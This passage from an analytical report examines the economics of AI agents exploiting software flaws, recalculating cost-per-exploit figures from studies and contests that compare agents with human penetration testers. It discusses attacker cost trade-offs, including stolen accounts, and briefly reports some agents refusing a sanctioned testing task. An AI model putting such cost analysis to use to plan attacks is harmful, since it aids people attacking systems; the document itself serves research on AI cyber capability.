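No one could have bought the $1.42 run. Companies rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found only one such change among the proprietary models in its data. To get a lower price, an attacker usually has to switch to another model, which will use a different number of tokens and succeed at a different rate.

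Fang and colleagues expected GPT-4's costs to drop because GPT-3.5's had fallen more than threefold in a year. But GPT-3.5 didn't exploit any of the 15 flaws they tested, so its low price didn't help attackers.

A newer model may use fewer tokens because it needs fewer steps to find an exploit, or more because it writes long passages of reasoning or keeps going where GPT-4 had to stop. Fang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's context window, the amount of text it could take in at once, had limited how many actions their agent took. Models also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

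The $3.56 per success in the table combines the price of Opus 5.5 with GPT-4's token use and success rate, so it could be too high or too low. A newer agent might use 1 million input tokens per run, the bottom of the range Lu and colleagues measured on CyberGym, and succeed 80% of the time. Input alone would then cost $5 per success without caching and about $0.63 with 92% of it cached (calculated here).

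Comparing an old inference price with a current wage is also a mistake, because the two costs never applied at the same time. If the expert in the one-day study earned $60 an hour instead of $50, the human cost would be $30 and the agent's advantage would rise from 2.8 times to 3.4 times, but only because the wage was more recent than the inference price.

### Three measures of cheaper AI

People who say AI is getting cheaper may mean the price of a token, the number of tokens a task takes, or the price of a fixed level of performance. These have changed at very different speeds.

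*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices to measure how token prices changed between January 2025 and July 2026. The price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year, while the price of a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year (95% confidence interval 10% to 59%). The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline in the price of ability came from new models that could do more for similar money. Half of that decline came in February and September 2025, and the price of ability did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

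Zhu's index covers only list prices, without caching discounts. It also uses a ratio of three input tokens to one output token, compared with about 200 to one in the one-day study. An agent's bill may therefore have fallen much faster than the index.

Tokens per task have risen in some areas and fallen in others. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about electronic circuits, compares models from before 2026 with those released since July. The median cost of a fully correct answer fell from $0.052 to $0.039, but only because cheaper models had begun to answer correctly. On any one question, the cost of a fully correct answer rose, because answers lengthened faster than token prices fell.

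The best evidence for exploits comes from SCONE-bench. Xiao and colleagues report that the median number of tokens for a successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models, so the same budget would buy 3.4 times as many exploits. The caption of their chart gives a fall of 65.8%, which would make it 2.9 times. It also gives an average fall of 22% per generation, apparently 65.8% divided by the three steps between the four models. Compounded, a total fall of 65.8% is about 30% per generation (recalculated here).

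Xiao and colleagues estimated token counts by dividing the number of characters by four. This is reasonable for English, but code and blockchain addresses usually take more tokens per character, so the true counts were probably higher. The percentage fall in tokens is more reliable if all the models produced a similar mix of text, but it may still differ from the fall in the bill. If the count includes each conversation only once, it omits the text the agent resends at every step. Without caching, that text grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so an agent that took 70% fewer steps would use about 91% less input.

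GPT-5 failed on all but two of the 2,849 contracts in the sweep, so savings on successful runs would have made almost no difference to the total cost. If those two runs cost the average of $1.22 each, using 70% fewer tokens on them would have cut the $3,476 bill by $1.71 (calculated here). To make a sweep cheaper, an agent has to spend less on contracts where it finds nothing.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

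Price falls are largest when researchers track the cost of reaching a particular score with the cheapest model available. Gundlach and colleagues found that this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the most cost-effective models on science, maths and programming benchmarks. The closest of these benchmarks to exploiting a flaw is SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real software. The estimated factor there was 4.7, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have risen.

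In September 2026, Emberson and Roodman of the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes one of their examples. OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on a test of doctorate-level science at $0.30 per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it at $0.0004. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on the price per token, ranged from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 a year, depending on the level of performance.

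Applying these rates to exploits would be a mistake. At a factor of 13 a year, the $8.80 exploit of April 2024 would have cost between one and two cents by October 2026, and at a factor of 5 it would have cost 16 cents (calculated here). The lowest comparable figures from 2026 are $0.86 for a crash on CyberGym and Quantro's median of $2.83 for a proof of concept. The targets differ, so these figures don't disprove the trend, but they don't support extending it to hacking.

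Emberson and Roodman warn that companies may train their models for well-known benchmarks, and they assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish whether it had fallen. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and his data covered just 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate.

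### Why the best results get more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as a fixed level of performance became cheaper. They explain that if, for example, inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

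*Razavi-Bench* shows how steeply the price can rise near the top scores. A score of about 88% cost under $3 for all 150 answers and 95% cost about $8, but the final 3.5 points cost another $20. An attacker who wants an easy flaw in a WordPress plugin can benefit from the falling price of what models could already do last year, but one who needs an exploit for a current browser probably has to pay for the newest model and a long run.

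Such a task also costs more when a human does it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that inference costs have risen because models now complete longer tasks, not because they have become more expensive compared with people. It estimates that inference costs about 3% as much as human labour for tasks that the best models complete half the time. If that figure covers a single attempt, allowing for failures would double it to about 6%. So a rising inference bill doesn't mean that the agent's cost advantage over a human is shrinking.

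METR, a group that tests AI agents, uses a curve to describe the score that an agent or a human reaches at each level of spending (METR 2026). A price cut makes every point on the agent's curve cheaper by the same factor. A better model changes the shape of the curve and can reach scores that the earlier model could not reach at any level of spending. Readers can adjust an old study for a price cut by arithmetic, but the effect of a better model has to be measured.

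Attackers may also respond to lower prices by making more attempts. *The Harness Effect* (2026), a paper on the cost of business agents, says that when tokens become cheaper, the best use of a budget shifts towards more tokens per task, and total spending can rise. Suppose an attacker in the website study stops when another exploited site would cost more than $40. At $4.189 per run, the attacker makes three tries per site, and the average cost is $14.29 per exploited site. If runs become 60% cheaper, a fifth try costs about $25 per additional exploited site. An attacker who then makes up to five tries exploits more sites, but the average cost falls by 50%, to $7.16, instead of by 60% (recalculated here).

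### The costs that cheaper tokens leave behind

Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of labour. If a person spends 15 minutes checking each exploit in the one-day study, at $60 an hour, the cost per exploit rises from $8.80 to $23.80. A tenfold cut in token prices would lower the inference cost to $0.88 and the total to $15.88, a fall of only a third. Even if tokens were free, the $15 of labour would remain, and the human's cost of $25 would be only 1.7 times the agent's.

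If inference costs *I*, everything else costs *L*, and prices fall by a factor of *k*, then:

> new total = *I*/*k* + *L*

The table recalculates some of the earlier cases with a tenfold cut in inference prices, assuming that other costs stay the same and that the whole $20 for WordPress is inference.

| Case | Inference | Other costs | Total now | After a tenfold price cut | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
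| One-day flaw, with an assumed check | $8.80 | $15 | $23.80 | $15.88 | 33% |
| WordPress zero-day | $20 | $30 to $60 | $50 to $80 | $32 to $62 | 23% to 36% |
| Chrome exploit chain in Discord | $2,283 | $1,200 | $3,483 | $1,428 | 59% |
| Correct patch by Claude Code | $3.62 | $72.73 | $76.35 | $73.09 | 4% |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, all teams | $82,000 | $277,000 | $359,000 | $285,200 | 21% |

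Falling token prices reduce the cost of the Chrome exploit most, because its model fees were nearly twice its labour cost. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the other cost is computing, which may also get cheaper, though not at the same rate as tokens.

A better model can also reduce labour by getting stuck less often or reporting fewer false positives. In the Chrome case, a model that needed two hours of help instead of 20 would have saved $1,080 at the old token prices, about half as much as the tenfold price cut saves. For an attacker with almost no labour to pay for, the cost per exploit falls nearly in proportion to token prices.

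### Whose price applies

List prices are the easiest to verify, but many buyers pay less. Large customers negotiate discounts that Zhu could not observe. Providers also discount batch processing for customers who can wait. This suits work that a model can do in a single reply, such as ranking files before a search. An agent can't easily use batch processing because it needs each reply before it can take the next step. If each reply took an hour, a run of 24 actions would take a day.

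With a flat subscription, each additional run costs nothing until the user reaches a limit. A $20 monthly plan comes to $4 per exploit if the agent produces five that month and $0.40 if it produces 50. These figures are hard to compare over time because companies can change the limits without changing the fee. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, users have the impression that their credits run out faster with each new model.

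Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own or rented hardware, where the cost per run depends on how busy the machine is. A hypothetical server that costs $20 an hour adds $0.20 to each run if it handles 100 runs an hour, and $2 if it handles ten. But according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3, scores only about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

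Cheap tokens don't guarantee cheap exploits here either. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), the Cybench comparison discussed earlier, includes the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash, bought through hosting companies. It solved 86.4% of the challenges at a published $1.45 per solve, while GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% at $1.16. DeepSeek averaged 145 tool calls per run and GPT-5.5 averaged 21, so the difference in token use outweighed any difference in price per token.

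An attacker using a stolen account pays only what it cost to steal or buy the account, while its owner pays for the tokens. The tokens' list price therefore overstates the attacker's cost, but the owner or provider may close the account during a run.

If a model refuses the task, as Claude Fable 5 did on Cybench, its price can't be used to estimate the cost of an exploit. Whether a model refuses may depend on the customer. A security company with a verified account may be able to use a cheap, capable model that an anonymous attacker can't, so the two can pay different amounts for the same exploit on the same day.

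## The human side: hours, wages and billing rates

The three Illinois papers compare their agents with human times that the authors estimated without timing anyone at the task.

### Where the human times come from

For the website study, Fang and colleagues carried out several of the hacks themselves, then estimated that each attempt takes 20 minutes. They assumed a rate of $50 an hour, based on a salary of $100,000 a year. Five attempts therefore cost $83, which they rounded to $80.

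The paper doesn't explain why it assumes five attempts. If the number mirrors the agent's five runs per site, the comparison is unfair to the human, because the agent's $9.81 covers an average of only 2.3 runs. An analyst who succeeded on the first attempt would cost $17, which would shrink the agent's cost advantage from 8.2 times to 1.7 times. The five attempts may instead represent an analyst who, like the agent, doesn't know which flaw to look for and tests for several kinds before finding the right one. In that case five may be too few. With 15 kinds of flaw to test for in random order, an analyst would need eight checks on average, which would cost $133 (recalculated here). A real expert would skip some of them, such as a file-upload attack on a site with no upload form.

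The one-day paper cites the website study for its human estimate, but the half-hour figure doesn't appear in that study. Fang and colleagues also count only one attempt by the expert this time. They note that the cost gap between human and agent is smaller than in their earlier work, and most of that difference comes from the changed human estimate. A single half-hour attempt at a website would cost $25, or 2.5 times the agent's $9.81, close to the one-day study's ratio of 2.8.

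In the zero-day study, Zhu and colleagues allow an hour and a half "to explore a website", which may or may not include writing the exploit. They don't report how long their own manual exploits took. The 5 to 24 hours per flaw for CVE-Bench include installing the software, which an attacker wouldn't have to do. Still, five hours at $50 an hour would cost $250, ten times the estimate in the one-day study.

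It is also unclear whether the imagined expert has the same information as the agent. Half an hour for a one-day flaw is plausible only if the expert also has the CVE description. In the zero-day study, the agents started with a user account, and an expert who had to obtain one first would need longer.

### Five hours against 99 cents

*AutoPT* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that scans a website for known flaws, picks one from the results, looks it up and tries to exploit it. The researchers based the human cost on the roughly five hours they took to reproduce all 20 flaws in their benchmark by hand. They divided an average tester's salary of $124,000 by 2,000 working hours to get $62 an hour, or $310 for the whole job. The agent cost $0.99 with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the paper reports a saving of 99.6%.

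The paper also gives a cost of $0.024 "per website", which is the cost per successful run. The $310 covers reproducing all 20 flaws, so comparing it with $0.024 would wrongly make the agent look almost 13,000 times cheaper. The paper bases its reported saving on the two totals, $0.99 for 100 runs (five per flaw) and $310 for reproducing each flaw once. The table recalculates the comparison in three ways. The count of eight distinct flaws comes from the paper's results for each flaw.

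| Basis of comparison | Agent | Human | Human ÷ agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total bills | $0.99 | $310 | 312 | 99.7% |
| Per successful run | $0.024 | $15.50 | 640 | 99.8% |
| Per distinct flaw exploited | $0.124 | $15.50 | 125 | 99.2% |

The ratio varies by a factor of five while the percentage saving hardly changes, so a percentage is a poor way to report differences this large.

None of the three rows accounts for the 12 flaws that the agent never exploited. A company that needed all 20 would have to pay someone to exploit the other 12. At 15 minutes each, that would cost $186 and reduce the saving from 99.6% to 40% (recalculated here). The saving would probably be smaller still, because Wu and colleagues classed eight of the 12 as complex.

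The paper also reports that the agent saved 10% of the time, since its 100 runs took 4.48 hours and the researchers took five. The agent spent 34 minutes per distinct flaw it exploited, compared with 15 minutes for a person. However, the researchers already knew which flaw each system had, so their time doesn't include searching for it.

### Salary, full cost and billing rate

A tester's hourly cost depends on which expenses and hours are counted. The Illinois papers and Wu and colleagues use salary alone. The fully loaded cost adds benefits, equipment and overhead. Assuming these come to 40% of salary, an employee on $50 an hour costs $70. Testers also spend time on training, meetings and writing reports. If only 1,200 of their 2,000 paid hours a year go on testing, each hour of testing costs the employer $117 (calculated here).

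A billing rate is what a client pays a firm for an hour of a tester's time. It has to cover the full cost of the employee, the hours the firm can't sell and a profit, so a rate of more than twice the tester's hourly pay can be normal.

The choice of hourly rate can decide whether the agent looks cheaper than the human. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2025) tested whether agents could turn an ordinary user account into an administrator's on 12 practice Linux machines. They took a penetration tester's average salary of $53 an hour from the job site Indeed and tripled it to get a "conservative" billing rate of $159, since firms typically charge $100 to $300. One professional solved nine of the machines in an hour, or $5.89 per exploit at the salary and $17.67 at the billing rate.

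Two versions of their GPT-4-Turbo agent each solved eight machines without hints. One kept a short summary of what it had learned and cost $1.54 per exploit, less than the human at either rate. The other kept a much longer history of its commands and cost $11.43. Happe and colleagues conclude that this second version could make sense for a client that would otherwise hire a firm, but not for a testing company that wants to replace its own staff. The human costs as much per exploit as this version at $103 an hour (recalculated here), so even a client would pay less for the human if the firm charged $100.

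For an employer, the right figure depends on how the agent would change its spending. If the agent lets the company avoid hiring a tester, the company saves the fully loaded cost of that hire. If the tester is already on the payroll and has time to spare, the company saves almost nothing in the short run.

The billing rate is the right hourly price for a client, but the client pays for more than an exploit. Testers usually write a report that helps the client fix the problems, and in many tests they look for as many flaws as possible. Their rate is also a poor guide to the price of a zero-day. Happe and colleagues cite interviews in which professionals said they would never look for unknown flaws when attacking a company network, because they lack the time. They rely on known flaws and insecure settings, while security researchers look for new flaws.

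### The break-even wage and time

When the human's time is a guess, it helps to calculate how long the work would have to take for the costs to be equal:

> break-even time = agent's cost per exploit ÷ human's hourly cost

> break-even wage = agent's cost per exploit ÷ human hours per exploit

In the one-day study, the agent's $8.80 would pay for 10.6 minutes of an expert's time at $50 an hour. If the expert needs the full half hour, the break-even wage, at which the human and the agent cost the same, is $17.60 an hour. In the zero-day study, the agent's cost would pay for 29 minutes, and the break-even wage is $16.27. In the website study, the figures are 11.8 minutes and $5.89, counting all 100 minutes of assumed human work.

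The next table keeps the agent's cost at $8.80 and varies both human assumptions. Each entry is the human's cost divided by the agent's, so an entry below 1 means the human is cheaper.

| Hourly cost | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| $25 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 14 |
| $50 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 28 |
| $100 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 17 | 57 |
| $159 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 | 90 |
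| $300 | 5.7 | 17 | 51 | 170 |

The human is cheaper in four of the 24 cases, all with a low wage or a very quick exploit. The published ratio of 2.8 assumes half an hour of work at $50 an hour. The ratio triples in the next column to the right, and also triples if the $50 is replaced with the billing rate of $159.

The agent's cost is uncertain too. If it is $20.31, the cost per distinct flaw across all 75 runs, every entry in the table falls by more than half. The break-even wage for half an hour of work then rises to $40.62 an hour, not far below the assumed $50.

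The calculation is also useful when a study gives no human time. In their test on a practice company network, Happe and Cito write that the agent's $17.47 per compromised account "compares favourably" with a salary of $53.09 an hour and billing rates of $100 to $300 an hour. A price per account can't be compared directly with an hourly rate. The agent is cheaper than an employee only if a tester needs more than about 20 minutes per account. For a client, the threshold is about 10 minutes at $100 an hour and three and a half at $300 (calculated here). These times are short, so Happe and Cito may well be right, but they don't estimate how long a tester would take.

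### What an attacker's time is worth

A criminal who works alone pays no salary or billing rate, so the cost of their time is what they could have earned elsewhere in the same hours. In the website study, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a full analysis would require knowledge of "the internals of black hat organizations", and they did not attempt one.

A US salary is a poor estimate of this cost for someone in another country. Suppose an attacker could earn $10 an hour in other work and can exploit a one-day flaw in half an hour. Doing it by hand costs $5 in lost earnings, less than the agent's $8.80. For an attacker who could earn $159 an hour as a consultant, the same half hour costs $79.50. Model prices vary much less between countries than wages do, so an agent saves the least money where skilled labour is cheap.

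Even then, a skilled attacker may prefer the agent because it can work on many targets at once. One person can work only so many hours a day, however low the wage.

An attacker's own wage is irrelevant if they can't write the exploit themselves. They would have to hire someone, buy a finished exploit or spend months learning. If they can't do any of these, the agent enables an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and a ratio of wages to token costs can't measure that.

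### Counting the human's failures

The hour in *LLMs as Hackers* covered all 12 machines, including the three that the tester didn't solve. Dividing the $53 by 12 instead of by the nine solved machines would give $4.42 per machine attempted, which is lower than the cost per exploit of $5.89.

The Illinois studies and Wu and colleagues instead calculate the human cost as if the expert always succeeds, partly because of how they chose their targets. Both Zhu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues kept only flaws they had exploited by hand. An expert seeing these flaws for the first time under a fixed time limit would probably fail to exploit some of them.

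An expert's failures matter most when the expert and the agent cost about the same. An expert who spends ten minutes on each one-day flaw at $50 an hour costs $8.33 per attempt, slightly less than the agent's $8.80 per success. If one attempt in four fails, the expert's cost per success rises to $11.11 and the agent is cheaper (calculated here).

### Experts with scanners and models

Testers already automate much of their work. According to Happe and Cito, testers use scanners such as nmap, OpenVAS and Nessus, which run thousands of checks but usually leave exploitation to the tester. The professional in *LLMs as Hackers* used a free script to gather information about the machines. So the human cost in these comparisons should be the cost of an expert who uses tools and, increasingly, a language model.

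The Illinois papers test scanners only on their own. ZAP and Metasploit, two free security tools, exploited none of the flaws in the one-day and zero-day studies. In the one-day study, Fang and colleagues could not run them on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages. These results show that the agent did more than the scanners alone, but they don't show how much time a scanner saves an expert.

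A model can save an expert time without replacing the expert. If $1 of tokens cut the expert's time in the one-day study from 30 minutes to 15, the human's cost would fall from $25 to $13.50. The human would then cost about 1.5 times as much as the agent, instead of 2.8 times (calculated here). As more experts use models, comparisons with a human working without one describe fewer of the people an agent might replace.

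An expert could also let the agent try first. Suppose the agent makes one run at each of the 15 one-day flaws and a person exploits the ones it misses. At a 40% success rate, the agent would exploit six flaws for $52.80 and the person would exploit the other nine for $225. The average across all 15, including the two the agent never exploited, is $18.52 per flaw, or 26% less than the human alone. This assumes that the harder flaws still take the person only half an hour each and that recognising the agent's successes costs nothing.

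Human help adds to the cost of an agent. When Happe and colleagues gave their cheaper agent a hint for each machine, such as a suggestion that the administrator might be reusing a password, it solved ten machines instead of eight. The model cost per exploit fell from $1.54 to $0.79, but this excludes the time spent giving hints. If each of the 12 hints took a tester one minute at $53 an hour, they would add $10.60 and raise the cost per exploit to $1.85 (recalculated here), more than the agent cost without hints. Each of the two additional exploits would still cost only about $3.

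## Studies in which people and agents did the same task

Researchers can measure the human's time, rather than guess it, by giving people and agents the same targets. *LLMs as Hackers* did this with one tester for one hour. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues did it with ten professionals on a network that staff and students were actively using.

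### Ten professionals on a live network

The target was a large research university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. People and agents started from the same kind of virtual machine and received login details for a university account. Lin and colleagues asked each person to work for at least ten hours within four days and paid them a flat fee of $2,000. Four of the ten people had found critical flaws in software with at least half a million users.

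The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor model that passes tasks to sub-agents, up to eight at once in this test. A separate module tries to reproduce each flaw before the agent submits it. Lin and colleagues ran two configurations once each. A1 used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. A2 used five supervisor models from three companies, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only findings from the first ten hours counted.

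The score rewards difficult and serious flaws:

> score = sum over valid findings of (technical complexity + severity weight)

The severity weight is 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. Technical complexity is the difficulty of detecting the flaw plus the difficulty of exploiting it, each on a scale up to 10. If the participant only confirmed that the flaw existed, the score subtracts a fifth of the exploit difficulty instead of adding all of it. A critical flaw with a detection difficulty of 2 and an exploit difficulty of 8 therefore earns 18 points if exploited (8 + 2 + 8) and 8.4 if only confirmed (8 + 2 − 1.6).

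The best person, labelled P1, scored 111.4, and the lowest-scoring person got 25.4. Among the 15 participants with a score, A2 came second with 95.2 and A1 seventh with 53.2. Codex with GPT-5 scored 38.6, ahead of only two people, and two versions of an agent called CyAgent came last. Three more agent set-ups found nothing, because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo got stuck while exploring the network.

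### Second place and $18 an hour

A2, the ARTEMIS variant that placed second, cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 rate for a professional. A1 cost $18.21 an hour and scored lower than five of the ten people. The paper's abstract gives ARTEMIS's second-place finish and compares the $18 hourly cost of "certain ARTEMIS variants" with the professional rate, so a reader could easily conclude that an agent costing $18 an hour beat nine of the ten people.

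Lin and colleagues also write that A1 found about as many flaws as A2 for about a quarter of the cost. The total bills were $291.47 for A1 and $944.07 for A2, so A1 cost nearly a third as much. Each submitted 11 findings, but only six of A1's were valid, compared with nine of A2's.

The $60 an hour comes from an average US salary for penetration testers, and nobody in the study was paid that rate. The testers' fee of $2,000 for ten hours comes to $200 an hour, which is within the usual range of billing rates. The fee may also have covered things an ordinary client doesn't ask for, such as permission to record everything on the tester's screen.

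The next table shows each bill divided by the number of valid findings. The ten people had 69 valid findings between them, 27 of which were critical. The amounts in the last two columns were recalculated for this report, and the ten-hour rows assume the agents spent money at a steady rate.

| Participant and bill | Total | Per valid finding | Per critical finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, ten hours | $182 | $30 | $91 |
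| A1, 16 hours | $291 | $49 | $146 |
| A2, ten hours | $590 | $66 | $118 |
| A2, 16 hours | $944 | $105 | $189 |
| Ten people at $60 an hour | $6,000 | $87 | $222 |
| Ten people at the fee paid | $20,000 | $290 | $741 |

The ten-hour rows are fairer to the agents, because the 16-hour bill includes six hours in which their findings could not count. Over ten hours, A1 was 2.9 times cheaper than the people at $60 an hour, and A2 was 1.3 times cheaper. With the 16-hour bill, A2 was more expensive than the people per valid finding but still cheaper per critical one.

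The cost per finding varied widely around the average for the people. P1 and P4 each had 13 valid findings, which comes to $46 per finding at $60 an hour. Two others had three each, or $200 per finding. A company that could pick a tester as productive as P1 or P4 would pay less per finding than with A2, but about 50% more than with A1. The human costs all assume exactly ten hours per person, which is only approximate, since P1 did a lot of exploring from outside the network before receiving the virtual machine.

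### What a valid finding is worth

An agent can have a low cost per finding simply because it stopped early. Codex finished in under 20 minutes with four valid findings, and its severity score implies that at least two were critical. Lin and colleagues don't give its cost, but at A1's hourly rate 20 minutes would cost about $6, or $1.50 per valid finding (calculated here). Codex stopped after finding some easy flaws, so this figure can't be used to estimate what the next finding would have cost.

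The count also gives a confirmed flaw the same weight as a working attack. P4's 13 findings include several outdated servers with publicly known flaws. The scoring formula shows that P4 can have exploited only two or three of the 13, so its cost per exploited flaw was at least $200 instead of $46 (calculated here). The formula also suggests that A2 didn't exploit two of its five critical flaws, one in old remote-login software and one in the servers that translate web addresses. Those two probably earned A2 17.2 points, without which it would have come fourth.

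Severity ratings don't fully solve this problem. P1 reported that anyone could read the university's user directory without a password, and the flaw was rated low. A similar report from A2 was rated critical, apparently because A2 had also found login details there. The published scores also contain at least one inconsistency. The severities listed for P4's findings add up to 72 points, not the 64 in the results table. The higher figure would put P4 only 1.4 points behind A2.

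Participants could also report the same kind of problem as one finding or several. A1 submitted default passwords on two generations of Dell's server-management hardware as two findings, while A2 submitted default or missing passwords on several management systems as one. Combining A1's two findings would have raised its cost per valid finding from $30 to $36.

The 69 valid findings covered only 49 different flaws because more than one tester found some of them. The $87 average is right for a company that hires one tester, since no one else would duplicate that tester's findings. A company that hired all ten would pay for many findings more than once, so each distinct flaw would cost $122 at $60 an hour, or $408 at the fee paid (recalculated here).

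People and agents missed different things, so neither side's findings could simply replace the other's, whatever each cost. Eight of the ten people found a way to take over Windows machines through a remote-control device with a web page. ARTEMIS, which has trouble with graphical interfaces, reported only minor problems with the same device. Both ARTEMIS configurations broke into an old Dell management server that none of the people did. Modern browsers would not open the server's login page because its encryption was outdated, and the people gave up, while ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that ignored the warning.

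### Watching, checking and chance

A researcher watched the agents in real time and could stop them, while a member of the university's IT department watched the network. Lin and colleagues also monitored the people by recording their screens, typing and network connections. IT staff approved actions that the network's defences would normally have blocked.

A comparison that includes the cost of observers has to include it for both sides. If an observer cost $60 an hour, charging one only to A1 would raise its cost per valid finding from $30 to $130 and make the people look cheaper at $87. Charging one for every human hour too would raise the people's cost to $174, and A1 would again be cheaper (calculated here). For a company, the right choice depends on whether it would watch an agent more closely than a hired tester.

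Counting the cost of checking reports for both sides narrows A1's advantage over the people, because 69 of the people's 71 reports were valid. If each report took half an hour to check at $60 an hour, the cost per valid finding would be $85 for A1, $102 for A2 and $118 for the people (calculated here). A1's advantage would shrink from 2.9 times to 1.4.

Lin and colleagues say they designed the second version of the ARTEMIS scaffold after studying how P2, who placed third, had attacked the network. If A1 and A2 used that version, their results depend partly on a professional's earlier work against the same target. Whichever version they used, the bills don't include this design work.

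With one run per configuration, luck could explain much of the difference. If valid findings occur independently at a constant average rate, A1's six findings are compatible with a true cost of $14 to $83 each, and A2's nine with $35 to $143 (95% confidence intervals, calculated here for ten hours). The human average falls well inside A2's range. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are too small for statistical tests. They also note that most penetration tests last one to two weeks and that the IT department knew about this one, so the study can't show how often a defended network would have stopped either side.

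### The 156-fold saving reported for CAI

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report a far larger ratio in *CAI*, a paper on an open-source agent framework that most of them developed at the Spanish company Alias Robotics. They compared CAI with people on 54 hacking exercises. The model fees were $109, and the human work would have cost $17,218 at €45 ($48.54) an hour. They conclude that CAI was 156 times cheaper and 11 times faster.

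The human times are real records, but some are poor measures of how long people worked. For exercises on the training platform Hack The Box, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used the "first blood", the time until someone first solved the exercise. Three puzzles rated "very easy" took between two and five days to be solved, while people solved several others with the same rating in under three minutes. The long times therefore almost certainly include days when nobody was working on the puzzle. These three puzzles account for 227 of the 355 human hours in the comparison, and CAI solved them in a total of 135 seconds.

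Another 84 hours come from the robotics category. That is exactly three and a half days, so it looks more like elapsed time or an estimate than a record of hours worked. The table removes these times step by step. The last two rows are recalculated here, and the final row ignores the few cents to $3 that CAI spent on the three puzzles.

| Exercises included | Human hours | Human cost | CAI's cost | Human ÷ agent |
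|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 355 | $17,218 | $109 | 156 (as published) |
| Without the three puzzles | 128 | $6,223 | $109 | 57 |
| Also without robotics | 44 | $2,149 | $102 | 21 |

CAI's advantage in speed shrinks even more, from 11 times to 1.4.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider another part of their data more realistic. On Hack The Box "machines", whole computers that players take over in several stages, people compete much harder to be first. The fastest people beat CAI on 10 of 11 machines and needed 16 hours in total, compared with CAI's 27. At the paper's hourly rate, those 16 hours cost $784. Even if CAI had spent its entire $109 on these machines, it would have cost about a seventh as much (recalculated here).

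The $109 doesn't include human help, which some runs needed. One researcher watched many of the runs at once, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think CAI could finish all 11 machines in parallel within six hours. Six hours of that researcher's time at the same rate would add $291, and the agent would then cost about half as much as the people. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also chose the best combination of model and agent set-up for each exercise, and the $109 excludes whatever they spent on the other combinations.

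Other choices understate the human cost. A first-blood time is that of the fastest of many players, and €45 an hour is low pay for someone that fast. An average tester would take longer, which would raise the human cost. The evidence therefore supports a clear saving on these exercises in early 2025, probably by a factor of between two and 20, but not 156.

*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) still repeats the comparison of $109 with $17,218 and calls the second amount "equivalent human labor". It also says that CAI solved challenges 37% faster than elite human teams in the contests of 2025, whereas *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) claims a 20-fold speed advantage for that year's contests. The two claims may refer to different events or teams. Either way, converting a contest finishing time into wages requires knowing how many people were on the team and how long they worked.

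### Palisade's contests with human teams

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two Hack The Box contests that Palisade Research let AI agents enter in March 2025. The first lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in code-breaking and analysing programs. Four of the seven agents solved 19, and the best, CAI, finished 20th of 403 teams. The organisers chose challenges that could be solved without contacting another computer, and aimed for a difficulty at which their own agent would solve about half.

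The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 challenges and 8,129 human teams. CAI solved 20 and finished 859th. Palisade's three agents solved between two and five, partly because the researchers hadn't built them to interact with other machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required.

Rankings like these depend on which teams are counted. CAI's 20th place was in the top 5% of registered teams, but 245 of those teams solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, it was in the top 13%. In Cyber Apocalypse, it was in the top 10% and top 21% respectively. The agents and people also spent different amounts of time on the task. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that they switched CAI off after three hours in both contests. It was in 22nd place in Cyber Apocalypse at that point, and other teams overtook it over the following days.

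Hack The Box timed participants from when they downloaded the files or started the target to when they submitted the answer, which is a more useful measure of human time than first blood. From the median times, Petrov and Volkov estimate that the agents could solve half of the challenges that took people about an hour. These times can include breaks and leave out people who opened a challenge but never solved it, so they aren't the same as the paid hours needed per success.

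Petrov and Volkov give no cost for running the agents. They mention only the $7,500 in prizes, which the organisers paid to attract entries and which did not depend on how many tokens the agents used. They do report that CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their framework, while the developer of an agent called Imperturbable spent 17 hours adapting existing tools. At $60 an hour, that is $30,000 and $1,020 (calculated here). Both agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. CAI's developers could use their framework for many other things, but someone who only wanted to enter this contest would have had little reason to build it.

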